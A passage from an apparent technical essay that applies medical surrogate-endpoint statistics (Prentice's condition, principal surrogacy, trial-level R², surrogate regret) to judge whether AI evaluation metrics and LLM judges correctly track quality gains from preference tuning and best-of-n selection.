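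The interval is so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculate that with an effect of that size, even if a surrogate explains the whole effect, a study has at most a 39% chance of showing that it explains at least half. With an effect of four standard errors, the chance rises to 92%. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that researchers who have measured the true endpoint that precisely no longer need a surrogate for that treatment.

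Despite its name, the proportion explained can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the slope b is the same for tuned and untuned outputs, it equals

b × (gain in S) / (gain in Q)

Suppose b is 0.5. If tuning raises the metric by 2 and quality by 0.5, the proportion explained is 2. If quality falls by 0.5 instead, the proportion is −2. If two metrics have the same slope, the one that rises more also has the higher proportion explained, even if the extra rise is inflation rather than better quality.

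A surrogate can also have a low proportion explained for reasons unrelated to inflation. Buyse and Molenberghs analyzed a trial of interferon in 190 people with a retinal disease, using loss of vision at six months as a surrogate for a larger loss at one year. Interferon roughly doubled the odds of both losses, and people with the early loss had 19 times the odds of the later one. Yet the proportion explained was only 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Ten times as many patients with the same results would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75.

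### Why the reward itself can pass

The running example from the second section shows how a shared error affects these measures. The reward R and the metric M share an error, while the metric M′ shares none with R but has a larger error of its own. All three have a correlation of 0.71 with quality.

Best-of-n selects among the outputs for a prompt by their rewards alone. Once we know an output's reward, knowing that it was selected adds no information about its quality. The reward therefore meets Prentice's condition exactly, whatever the distribution of its errors.

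Under best-of-16, the reward rises by 2.50 and quality by 1.25, so the raw gain is twice the true one. But half of the reward's variance among untuned outputs is error, so an output with a reward one unit higher has, on average, only half a unit more quality. Multiplying the reward's gain by this slope gives 1.25, which is correct. The slope is also 0.5 for M and M′, with these results:

| Score | Raw gain | Gain in quality per unit of raw gain | Gain predicted from the untuned slope | Proportion explained |
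|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward R | 2.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Related metric M | 1.87 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated metric M′ | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

(A regression that pools equal numbers of untuned and selected outputs would give about 0.69 for M and 0.45 for M′, because selected outputs vary less in their rewards.)

Prentice's condition thus favors the related metric over an equally accurate unrelated one, and the reward over both. A single output's high M′ score is partly due to random error, which lowers the slope. These errors average out over many selected outputs, so the whole 1.25 gain in M′ is a gain in quality and halving it is a mistake. Halving is right for the reward because selection favors outputs with large positive reward errors. Freedman and colleagues describe the same difficulty with cholesterol, which varies between measurements of the same person. Adjusting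 for a single reading would leave some of the drug's effect unexplained even if the condition held.

Buyse and Molenberghs recommend reporting both the relative effect (the table's third column) and the correlation between surrogate and outcome within each treatment group. M′ has the best relative effect of the three, but one experiment yields only one such ratio, which may not hold for the next tuned model. A match in one experiment is also weak evidence for a surrogate. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) show that, under mild assumptions, any single variable the treatment affects can reproduce the average effect on the outcome when multiplied by the right constant. For example, if tuning happened to change the size of the image files, file size could reproduce that effect.

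If the condition holds, best-of-n users can predict the gain from selection before anyone rates a selected output. They have people rate ordinary outputs and estimate from the ratings how quality depends on the reward. The estimate has to come from comparisons within prompts, because in pooled data a selected output is more likely to come from a hard prompt than an ordinary output with the same reward is, and the condition fails. The ratings must also cover the rewards that selected outputs get. With n = 16, only about 4% of ordinary outputs have a reward as high as the average selected output, and with n = 100 only about 0.6% do.

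A reward can meet Prentice's condition even when selecting on it lowers quality. In one case from the second section, best-of-16 raised the reward by 2.79 and lowered quality by 0.56. The reward meets the condition because the slope of quality on reward among the candidates is −0.2, and −0.2 times 2.79 is −0.56. Rating ordinary candidates would have revealed the negative slope in advance.

This protection ends once training changes the relation between score and quality. Suppose training adds 3 to the shared error of every output and changes nothing else, perhaps by making all pictures more vivid. The reward rises by 3, and the slope from untuned outputs predicts a quality gain of 1.5, but the true gain is zero. At any given reward, a trained output is 1.5 units worse than an untuned one. The related metric also rises by 3, while M′ correctly stays the same. Ratings of untuned outputs cannot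 reveal the change, so people have to rate the trained generator's outputs.

### The path that bypasses quality

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. In the usual medical case, one arrow runs from the treatment (a drug) to the surrogate (blood pressure), and another runs from the surrogate to the true endpoint (strokes). Prentice's condition excludes "pathways that bypass" the surrogate, such as a toxic side effect that kills patients without changing their blood pressure.

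The causal order is different for an AI metric. Tuning changes the outputs and therefore their quality, which influences the metric's score. The score does not affect quality, because grading a finished picture does not change the picture.

A pretrained model shared by the reward and the metric shapes the reward, and through it the features of the tuned generator's outputs, such as vivid color. The same model helps compute the metric, so it also determines how the metric scores vivid color. Tuning can therefore change the metric through color without changing quality. This is the reverse of the toxic drug, which changes the true endpoint without changing the surrogate. CLIP guidance in GLIDE probably raised the CLIP score partly in this way, as strontium ranelate did with bone scan readings. Tuning can also cause both problems at once, for example by making colors more vivid and adding extra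 fingers that the metric does not register.

A regression within one experiment cannot adjust for the shared model, because that model is the same for every output. Researchers can detect its influence only by changing the reward or the metric, as Eisenstein and colleagues did when they compared reward models from the same pretraining run with reward models from different runs.

### The surrogate paradox

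Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, introduced the term surrogate paradox for cases where a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true endpoint, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the true endpoint. They showed this can happen even when the surrogate satisfies Prentice's condition.

For an AI example, suppose a metric grades pictures as low, medium or high. People accept 20% of the low pictures, 90% of the medium ones and 70% of the high ones, whether or not the generator has been tuned, so Prentice's condition holds. Before tuning, 10% of pictures are low, 60% medium and 30% high. Tuning moves most of the medium pictures up, leaving 10% low, 10% medium and 80% high. The average grade rises, but people now accept 67% of the pictures instead of 77%. The metric correlates positively with acceptance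 both before and after tuning, because people accept the low pictures so much less often than the rest. Dean and colleagues note that ruling out the paradox also requires a guarantee of monotonicity. Here that would mean people accept higher-graded pictures at least as often as lower-graded ones.

Tyler VanderWeele worked out what can cause the paradox, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists the questions about a surrogate that follow from those causes. One is whether the treatment might harm the true endpoint other than through the surrogate. The drugs in CAST probably did, and tuning does if it adds flaws that the metric misses.

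Another is whether the surrogate and the outcome are associated only because something else affects both. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give an example that translates easily. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and an easy prompt adds an amount α to both the metric and quality. Tuning raises the metric by 1 and lowers quality by 1 on every prompt. If each score also has independent random noise with variance 1, and half the outputs come from the tuned generator, the correlation between metric and quality is

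(α² − 1) / (α² + 5)

With α = 10 the correlation is 0.94, so the metric predicts quality very well even though tuning has made every kind of output worse. Among easy prompts alone, or hard prompts alone, the correlation is −0.2. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's criteria do not account for such common causes. Researchers who test an AI metric can at least include the prompt in the regression, since prompt difficulty is probably the most important common cause.

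VanderWeele's remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome. Suppose half the prompts ask for portraits, where each additional point on the metric goes with a point of quality, and half ask for diagrams, where the metric is unrelated to quality. If tuning raises the metric by 3 on diagrams and lowers it by 1 on portraits, the average score rises by 1 and average quality falls by 0.5. Researchers would see this if they thought to analyze portraits and diagrams separately.

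### Principal surrogacy

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a causal definition of a surrogate to replace Prentice's statistical one. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, each patient in a trial has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, but researchers observe only one of them. The surrogate also has two potential values for each patient, and Frangakis and Rubin group patients by that pair of values. Treatment cannot move a patient between groups, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a group shows a causal effect.

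A principal surrogate must satisfy causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect the true endpoint only in patients whose surrogate it affects. According to *Hard, harder, hardest*, if a surrogate is good, the treatment should have little or no effect on the true endpoint in patients whose surrogate would be the same with or without treatment, and some effect in the rest.

In medicine, nobody can observe both values for the same patient. Margueritte and colleagues note that even infinitely many randomized trials would not reveal how individual effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are related. AI researchers, however, can give the same prompt to the tuned and the untuned generator, and with an image generator they can also start both from the same random noise. They can then collect the prompts on which the metric gave both outputs about the same score and ask people which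 output they prefer. A consistent preference for either generator would violate causal necessity. Grounding DINO and ORM often gave clean and flawed images the same score, so they would probably fail this test for a tuning method that removed artifacts.

Random error in the metric is a problem for this test too. In the running example, we can compare each best-of-16 selection with a separately drawn ordinary output. When the two have the same reward, they also have the same quality on average. When they have the same M, the selected output is still better by about 0.4, and when they have the same M′, by about 0.7. M′, the unrelated metric, again does worst, although only its average gain is correct.

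A test of causal necessity can miss an error shared by the reward and the metric. If tuning raises the metric on every prompt but improves nothing, no prompt has an unchanged score and changed quality, so causal necessity holds. Researchers also need to check whether people see an improvement on the prompts where the metric rose.

### Applying the criteria to translation

Kovacs and colleagues' translation experiment nearly provides the data for these tests. The greedy translations can serve as the untuned outputs, and XCOMET-XXL, which was not used in the selections discussed here, can serve as the surrogate.

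| Decoding | Change in XCOMET-XXL from greedy | Change in human error points from greedy |
|---|---|---|
| QE decoding with MetricX-QE | +2.1 | +0.25 |
| Average rank over many metrics | +2.9 | −0.25 |

Both methods changed the human ratings significantly and raised XCOMET-XXL, so the first two criteria seem to be met. The third is plausible because developers trained XCOMET to predict human ratings, but the averages do not show how closely its scores matched the human ratings of these translations.

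Prentice's condition could hold for either method but is unlikely to hold for both. If the relation between XCOMET-XXL and errors is a straight line, average-rank decoding meets the condition only if each additional point of XCOMET-XXL goes with about 0.086 fewer error points. Both methods are compared with the same greedy translations, so the same slope must apply to QE decoding. There it predicts 0.18 fewer error points, but raters found 0.25 more. Prentice's point about treatments applies here too, since the metric, source passages and raters are the same but the two methods select translations differently.

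The calculation is rough because the XCOMET-XXL averages cover 14 language pairs and the human ratings cover only six. A proper test needs each translation's XCOMET-XXL score, error points, passage and decoding method. With 400 passages in each of six language pairs, there would be 2,400 translations per method. Researchers could estimate the slope within passages, check whether it differs between greedy and selected translations, and calculate the proportion explained with its interval. The interval might still be wide. An effect of about two standard errors is enough for statistical significance, but Freedman and colleagues recommend four.

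### Accurate predictors that make poor surrogates

Dean and colleagues' work on AI predictions as clinical surrogates shows that a model can predict the true endpoint accurately and still misestimate a treatment's effect. The error in the estimated effect is the model's average error after treatment minus its average error before, so even a large prediction error cancels out if the treatment doesn't change it.

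They demonstrated this in a simulation where a patient's outcome depends on two hidden quantities and the treatment raises only the first. The model receives a measurement of each quantity, which can be exact or noisy. The true effect, calculated from the simulation's equations, is about 0.66.

| Measurement of the quantity that treatment changes | Measurement of the other quantity | Variation in outcomes predicted (R²) | Error in estimated effect |
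|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Slightly noisy | 0.807 | −0.010 |
| Slightly noisy | Exact | 0.807 | −0.217 |
| Exact | Very noisy | 0.515 | −0.010 |

The first two models predict outcomes equally well, but the second misses about a third of the treatment's effect. The third predicts outcomes much less accurately than the second but is a much better surrogate. A metric for evaluating preference tuning should therefore measure what the tuning changes, even if it is less accurate about the rest and agrees less with people overall.

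Dean and colleagues also tested a real model that predicts heart failure from electrocardiograms. Given one patient who later developed heart failure and one who did not, the model assigned the higher risk to the first about 85% of the time. They applied it to breast cancer patients before and after treatment with anthracyclines (644 patients) or trastuzumab (195), which can damage the heart. They then compared the predicted changes in risk with estimates from the patients' actual long-term outcomes.

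The model's predictions came closer for anthracyclines than for trastuzumab. Anthracyclines damage the heart's structure, while trastuzumab blocks a signaling pathway and its effect is thought to be reversible, so the recordings may show anthracycline damage more clearly. When Dean and colleagues corrected the predictions using actual outcomes for half of the treated patients, the estimates for both drugs became consistent with the long-term outcomes. The comparison is weaker because the treatments were not randomly assigned. Still, the model was a better surrogate for one drug than for the other, and nobody could have told which from its accuracy figure.

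### Surrogate regret

Developers often use a metric to make a choice, such as which tuned version to release, and for that purpose the size of its error matters less than whether it leads to the right choice. Xu and colleagues define surrogate regret as the loss from letting the surrogate choose the treatment:

regret = E[Q when quality guides the choice] − E[Q when the surrogate guides the choice]

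Regret weights each wrong choice by the quality lost. In the running example, all three scores rise under best-of-16, so a developer using any of them would correctly adopt it. Regret is therefore zero for all three, even the reward, which overstates the gain by a factor of two. In a second case, the developer chooses between best-of-16 and the training that raised only the shared error, by 3. The related metric rises by 1.87 under best-of-16 and by 3 under training, so it favors training and has a regret of 1.25. The unrelated metric rises by 1.25 under best-of-16 and does not change under training, so it favors best-of-16 and has zero regret. Ranking the metrics by proportion explained would have selected the wrong one here.

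Regret can be calculated from Kovacs and colleagues' results. Among greedy decoding and the four alternatives compared in the machine translation section, the combination of MetricX-QE and MetricX had the highest XCOMET-XXL score, 85.6, and 1.53 human error points. Average-rank decoding scored 85.2 and had the fewest human error points, 1.27. Choosing by XCOMET-XXL therefore has a regret of 0.26 points and loses the whole improvement over greedy decoding, which had 1.52. The two XCOMET-XXL scores were close, but a developer who relied on the metric would still have chosen the combination.

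A developer can also choose a method separately for each prompt, as the scheme in *HPSv3* does when it picks a generator. If resources are limited, the metric has to rank prompts by how much they would benefit. Suppose half the prompts ask for photographs and half for diagrams, and the developer can use best-of-100 on only half of all prompts. Best-of-100 improves quality by 3 on photographs and 1 on diagrams, but the metric shows gains of 1 and 3. The metric correctly shows an improvement on both kinds, but a developer who follows its ranking would use best-of-100 on the diagrams. Average quality would rise by 0.5, compared with 1 if the developer picked prompts at random and 1.5 with the best choice.

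Xu and colleagues estimated regret on online advertising data from about 25 million users, including a randomly chosen group who saw no advertisement. The true endpoint was a purchase, and one surrogate was a visit to the advertiser's website. They describe the regret as small in every setting, and in absolute terms it was at most 0.2 purchases per 1,000 users. But the benefit of advertising was also small. When only 5% of users could be shown the advertisement, choosing them by predicted visits lost 24% to 32% of the purchases that the best choice would have gained, depending on the prediction method. When 20% could be shown it, the loss was 7% to 15%.

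## Tests of a surrogate across many experiments

A single experiment measures one effect of a treatment on the surrogate and one on the true endpoint. Researchers need many such experiments to learn whether the first effect predicts the second for a new treatment. A surrogate has trial-level surrogacy if treatment effects on the surrogate predict those on the true endpoint across these experiments. Agencies that assess new treatments for health systems treat this as the most important evidence for a surrogate, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. For preference tuning, each experiment would compare a tuned model with its untuned starting point, using both the metric and human ratings.

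### Fitting a line through many trials

Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, fitted a straight line to such pairs. For trial i, let sᵢ be the true effect on the surrogate and qᵢ the true effect on the endpoint. Their model is

qᵢ = α + β·sᵢ + eᵢ

where eᵢ is the trial's distance from the line. If the slope β is zero, the surrogate predicts nothing. If the distances are all zero, it predicts perfectly. The intercept α should also be zero, because a treatment that leaves a good surrogate unchanged should leave the endpoint unchanged too. Since trials only estimate the two effects, the model also allows for sampling error in both and for correlation between the errors.

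Daniels and Hughes applied this to 24 treatment comparisons from 15 HIV trials. The surrogate was the change in CD4 count over six months, and the endpoint was AIDS or death within two years. A treatment with a 10-cell advantage in CD4 count lowered the rate of AIDS or death by about 9%. When they left out each comparison in turn and predicted it from the rest, all 24 results fell inside the 95% prediction intervals, although the intervals were wide.

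Because of the scatter around the line, a small CD4 advantage did not guarantee any benefit. Even with a perfectly measured advantage, it took 20 to 30 cells before the prediction interval excluded zero benefit, and with the precision of a typical trial it took 30 to 40. In the trial of ddI and ddC that DeMets describes, ddI's advantage was only 20 cells, so this model would not have supported a confident prediction that ddI saves lives. (That trial measured CD4 counts after two months, which makes the comparison loose.)

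Earlier analyses of single placebo-controlled trials had found that CD4 count probably explained no more than about 30% of the effect of the drug AZT. This is consistent with the good predictions across trials because, as Daniels and Hughes point out, a surrogate can explain less than half of a treatment's effect and still predict that effect well if it explains about the same share for every treatment.

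### Two levels of association

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, built the distinction between patients and trials into one model. For patient j in trial i, with Z equal to 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest,

Sᵢⱼ = μᵢ + aᵢ·Zᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Qᵢⱼ = νᵢ + bᵢ·Zᵢⱼ + ηᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the trial's effects on the surrogate and the true endpoint, μᵢ and νᵢ are averages without treatment, and ε and η are the individual patient's deviations. The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between ε and η. In its simpler version, the trial-level R² is the squared correlation between the effects:

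R²(trial) = Cov(a, b)² / (Var(a) · Var(b))

For an image metric, a high individual-level R² would mean that pictures with higher scores are usually better. A high trial-level R² would mean that, across tuned models, gains in the metric closely predict gains in quality.

In advanced ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues tested time to disease progression as a surrogate for survival. They had 1,194 patients but too few trials (four), so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate experiment. The trial-level R² was 0.94 and the individual-level R² was 0.89. They also split the trial of interferon for retinal disease by hospital, since the proportion explained had been too imprecise to use there. Across 36 hospitals, they rejected vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at one year, with a trial-level R² of 0.69 and an individual-level R² of 0.48.

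Splitting a trial by hospital provides little evidence about a new treatment, because all the hospitals compare the same two treatments. The ovarian result shows how the effects vary between groups of patients. Buyse and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to assume that a new treatment will follow the same relation, and they think biological knowledge has to justify most of that leap.

### Disease-free survival in colon cancer

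One of the best validated surrogates is disease-free survival in trials of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery. It is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Sargent, Wieand and colleagues (2005), in *Disease-free survival versus overall survival as a primary end point*, pooled 18 trials with 20,898 patients to see whether disease-free survival at three years could replace overall survival at five. Both endpoints led to the same conclusion in 23 of 25 comparisons between treatments. Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring and validating surrogate endpoints in colorectal cancer*, reanalyzed these data and found a correlation of 0.92 between the treatment effects on the two endpoints, which corresponds to a trial-level R² of about 0.85.

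In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) gave doctors a way to judge how large an improvement in the surrogate has to be, which R² does not provide. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the true endpoint in a new trial. The threshold applies even if the trial is large enough to measure the surrogate effect exactly. In the colon cancer data, a treatment had to lower the rate of recurrence or death over three years by at least 19% before researchers could predict any gain in survival. With only one year of disease-free survival, it had to lower the rate by 39%. A treatment below the threshold might still prolong life, but its effect on the surrogate is too small to predict that.

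All 18 trials included chemotherapy based on the drug fluorouracil, and Sargent and colleagues limited their conclusion to such treatments. To test whether it applied more widely, Burzykowski and colleagues used the line fitted to these trials to predict survival in three Japanese trials of related oral drugs. They divided the Japanese trials into eight comparisons, some of them in rectal cancer. Every result fell within the prediction limits, but the limits were so wide that the test would have been hard to fail. In one comparison, treatment lowered the rate of recurrence or death by 31%. The model predicted a death rate 27% lower, with limits from 50% lower to 8% higher, and the observed rate was 9% lower.

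*Adjuvant Chemotherapy for Stage II Colon Cancer* reports that a later reanalysis of eight trials from 1998 to 2009 again supported the surrogate. The relation may still vary with disease stage. In *Two or three year disease-free survival (DFS) as a primary end-point*, Sargent, Shi and colleagues mention that their group had earlier proposed it is stronger in stage III than in stage II.

Many other surrogates have failed this kind of test. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* lists progression-free survival in most advanced solid tumors among the failures. Researchers have often endorsed it anyway. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed 47 analyses that concluded in its favor. Only 24 reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 gave no quantitative support.

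### Treating each change to an AI system as a trial

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the approach to AI products. Companies usually check a product change with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare an outcome, such as whether users got their problem solved. An offline evaluation, such as scoring by an LLM judge, is faster. Schultzberg treats each change (a new prompt, a different model) as one trial, with the evaluation as the surrogate and the users' outcome as the true endpoint.

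Developers usually validate metrics in other ways. HPSv2's accuracy measures how often it matches human choices about single pictures, and the rank correlation between the Remote Labor Index's judge and human graders measures how similarly they rank different AI agents. Neither figure shows whether a change that raises the score will also raise quality.

A surrogate can satisfy Prentice's condition within every experiment without satisfying trial-level surrogacy, and the reverse is also possible. Schultzberg proves this by constructing an example of each.

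In the first case, each change raises the average score by 1 or 2 points. Within each experiment, quality depends only on the score, so Prentice's condition holds. But the slope of quality against score differs between experiments. It is equally likely to be 1 or −1 when the change raises the score by 1 point, and equally likely to be 1/2 or −1/2 when the change raises it by 2. Every change therefore raises or lowers quality by exactly one unit, and its effect on the score does not predict which.

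In the second case, each change raises score and quality by the same amount, but each output's score and quality contain separate random noise. A change's effect on the score then perfectly predicts its effect on quality. Prentice's condition still fails because a single output's score is noisy, so knowing which version produced the output helps to predict its quality. The unrelated metric M′ in the running example fits this case.

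### How noise hides or exaggerates the relation

Each experiment measures both effects with some error, which weakens the observed relation:

observed R² = κ_S · κ_Q · true R²

where κ, the reliability, is the variance of the true effects divided by that variance plus the average error variance. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the evaluation have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and a standard error of 1, so their reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The effects on users have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and a standard error of 0.3, for a reliability of 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

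Subtracting the known error variances from the observed variances corrects for this. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.5, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. A single corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17.

The correction can also make a metric look much better than it is. It assumes that the errors in the two effects are unrelated, but if people rate the same outputs that the metric scores, a batch that happens to be unusually good raises both estimates. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, Schultzberg's corrected estimate averaged 0.86 when the true value was 0.60.

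Selection can cause similar errors. If a company tests only changes that scored well in the evaluation, the corrected R² can be 1 when the true value is 0.6. The WMT contest's organizers selected in this way in 2025, when they used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate.

### Ship, test or kill

With data from enough past changes, a developer can decide which new ones need an A/B test. Under Schultzberg's rule, the developer ships a change without a test if it has at least a 90% chance of helping users, drops it if that chance is at most 10%, and tests everything in between. The developer can also choose other limits. If the effects are normally distributed, each limit corresponds to a cutoff on the evaluation. The upper cutoff is a surrogate threshold effect for AI systems.

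In the example with a true R² of 0.6, the developer ships changes without a test if they gain at least 2.94 points on the evaluation and drops those that lose at least 3.02. These cutoffs classify 14% of changes as improvements and 6% as failures, so 80% still need a test even though the metric is fairly good. The upper cutoff falls to 1.85 points with an R² of 0.9 and rises to 4.84 points with an R² of 0.3, where only 2.6% of changes ship untested. Developers also need to keep testing a random share of the changes that would otherwise skip the test. Those changes produce no user data, so the relation could later break down without anyone noticing.

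Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on 183 tests in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. GPT-4o-mini rated the headlines from 0 to 100. The estimated effects on ratings and clicks were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The cutoff for shipping a headline was a gain of 134 points, more than the scale allows, so the rule required a test for every headline.

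The judge rated headlines on how clearly they told readers what they would get, without holding back the point to force a click. Such headlines may well attract fewer clicks, so the low figure does not show that LLM judges are bad at predicting clicks. The example does show that precise measurements do not help if the metric measures the wrong thing, and that the rule fails safely in that case.

### A judge that is more accurate on one arm

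An LLM judge can also make different mistakes on the two versions, the arms of the experiment. Suppose the judge passes or fails each output. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If both are the same in the two arms,

measured gain = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gain

The judge then only shrinks the gain, by the same factor for every change, and the trial-level R² stays the same.

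In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The change raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%, and a judge with the same error rates for both versions would show a gain of 1.7 points. If the judge's sensitivity is three points lower for the new version's outputs, perhaps because of their style, it passes 58.30% of them, compared with 58.55% of the old ones. The judge then shows a loss of 0.25 points when the true change is a gain of 2.0.

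A judge related to the reward is likely to err in the other direction. Tuning makes outputs more common if the reward scores them highly, and a related judge tends to overrate the same ones. It will therefore pass more of the tuned model's good outputs but also more of its bad ones. The last two rows below assume a shift of three points in each rate:

| Judge's accuracy on tuned outputs | True gain | Untuned outputs passed | Tuned outputs passed | Measured gain |
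|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on untuned outputs | +2.0 | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.70 |
| 3 points less sensitive | +2.0 | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 |
| 3 points more sensitive, 3 points less specific | +2.0 | 58.55% | 63.25% | +4.70 |
| 3 points more sensitive, 3 points less specific | −2.0 | 58.55% | 59.85% | +1.30 |

In the last row, tuning made the model worse, but the judge gave it a higher score. This is one form of what Pombal and colleagues call metric interference. Grading more outputs would reduce the random error in the judge's estimate of the change but would not correct the estimate.

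Shifts of this kind can be much larger than three points. Acceptance rates imply that the Remote Labor Index's automated judge passed at most about 3% of the bad projects from four earlier models, but at least 12% of those from GPT-5.5. The judge uses professional software poorly, which explains at least some of the difference, so the figures do not isolate the effect of relatedness.

With human labels on outputs from both arms, a developer could measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each arm. Without them, the developer may know only that neither rate differs by more than three points between the arms. In that case, a measured loss of 0.25 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

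### Why the intervention class matters

A constant bias toward tuned models would do little harm. In the running example, best-of-n on the related reward R raises the metric M by 1.5 times the gain in quality at every n. If every system used R this way, the trial-level R² would be 1, and dividing the metric gain by 1.5 would give the true gain in quality. These systems form an intervention class, a set of changes similar enough to share one relation between metric effects and quality effects.

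The metric can misrank systems when a developer compares different classes. System A, tuned on a reward related to the metric, gains 1.0 in quality and 1.5 on the metric. System B, tuned on an unrelated reward, gains 1.2 on both. The metric ranks A first although B is better. Both are ordinary systems. In the running example, A is almost exactly best-of-8 on R, and B is best-of-14 on an equally accurate reward that shares no error with M.

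The metric correctly scores both systems above the untuned model. It errs only in comparing the two, even though it predicts quality perfectly within each class. A high R² across both classes would not reveal the problem. Suppose researchers test three systems from each class, with quality gains of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The R² for all six is 0.78, well above the threshold of 0.6 in the review of cancer surrogates. Yet whenever two systems from different classes are equally good, the metric favors the one trained with the reward related to the metric.

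Pooling can also create a relation that doesn't exist within any class. Schultzberg constructs two classes, each with unrelated effects on the metric and the outcome, but both effects are low on average in one class and high in the other. Pooling the classes gives an R² of 0.81. Comparisons between models of very different ability carry this risk, because a stronger model tends to do better on every measure.

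In one of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of the changes followed a weaker relation than the rest, and nothing in the records identified them. The estimated R² was nearly right (0.34 instead of 0.33), but 26% of the changes shipped under the rule did not help users, although the rule was supposed to limit this share to 10%. A company that does not record which reward each model was tuned on could have the same problem.

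A class is defined by more than the relation between reward and metric. Training the weights can increase the error that the reward and metric share without improving quality at all, so best-of-n and training on the same reward may need separate lines. The starting model may matter too, as it seemed to when Hong and colleagues tuned two sizes of Janus-Pro on HPS.

Dividing systems into narrow classes leaves few in each. The Upworthy tests fell into ten classes of 9 to 27 headlines, too few to establish a relation in any class. In Daniels and Hughes's analysis, the slope was about twice as steep in placebo-controlled comparisons as in comparisons with another drug, but the estimates were so imprecise that a single line was still the better choice. One compromise is a hierarchical model, which gives each class its own line but pulls the lines toward one another when data are scarce. *Bayesian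 hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* develops such models for classes of medical treatment.

### The dataset that would settle the matter

To measure how much relatedness inflates a metric, researchers would tune many systems on rewards from several families, score every system with metrics from the same families, and have people rate each system against its untuned starting point. With A, B and a second metric, this time related to B's reward, a small version looks like this:

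| System | Gain in quality | Metric related to A's reward | Metric related to B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Each metric gives a larger gain to the system tuned on a reward related to that metric. Readers can see this from the metric columns alone, much as Li and colleagues' leakage score detects this kind of bias without human labels. But an error common to both rewards and both metrics would inflate all four metric gains, and readers could detect it only from the human-rated gains.

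Human ratings are the main expense, but one set per system serves every metric. Suppose people compare each tuned system's outputs with the untuned model's, and the systems' true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With 400 comparisons per system, the standard error is 2.5 points and the reliability is 0.8. With 100, the reliability drops to 0.5. Five reward families with 40 systems each would need 80,000 comparisons at 400 per system. That is about a seventh of the number of examples used to train PickScore, so groups that build reward models can afford it. People should rate outputs for different prompts from those the metrics score, so that errors in the ratings and the metric scores are unrelated.

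Among the studies described so far, the translation experiment by Kovacs and colleagues comes closest to such a test, because people rated the results of several selection methods. For the four methods compared earlier, the gains in XCOMET-XXL and in human ratings have a squared correlation of 0.26, but with four points almost any value could arise by chance. Hong and colleagues evaluated several image rewards on eight metrics, but GPT-4o, not people, graded the results. Shekhar and Zhang tuned on four rewards but had no human ratings comparing the tuned models with the untuned generator.

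The WMT contest collected human ratings but wasn't designed for this kind of test. Teams chose their own rewards, and Command A is the only model described above that people rated both with and without tuning. Its language pairs can be treated as separate experiments, as Buyse and colleagues did with hospitals, leaving out Korean because it has a different scale. Across the five usable pairs other than Egyptian Arabic, the squared correlation between the improvement in AutoRank and the change in human score is 0.44. Adding Egyptian Arabic, where the human score fell sharply, reduces it to almost zero.

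## Evaluation designs that expose a shared error

Most developers have only one tuned model to evaluate, but they can still look for a shared error. The available designs require anywhere from a few minutes of computing to several thousand human ratings. Each design detects some kinds of sharing and misses others.

### Scoring the same outputs with a less related metric

The easiest check is to score the outputs again with a metric without the suspected link to the reward. In *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models*, Muckley, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) did this for image compression, where one neural network stores a picture in few bits and another rebuilds it. On a standard set of test photographs, their system used 30% to 40% fewer bits than HiFiC, the leading earlier system, to reach the same FID.

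That result was open to doubt because the rebuilding network's training and FID both relied on ImageNet classifiers. The rebuilding network learned from a discriminator, which learned from labels that a third network assigned to small regions of each picture. Muckley and colleagues had trained this labeling network with the help of VGG, an ImageNet classifier, and got no good results without a loss of that kind. Inception-V3, which supplies FID's features, learned the same ImageNet classes, so FID might have improved without better pictures, as it did when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues resampled generated faces. Muckley and colleagues recomputed the Fréchet distance with features from SwAV, which learned without class labels. Their system still beat its competitors at every bit rate, on two sets of photographs.

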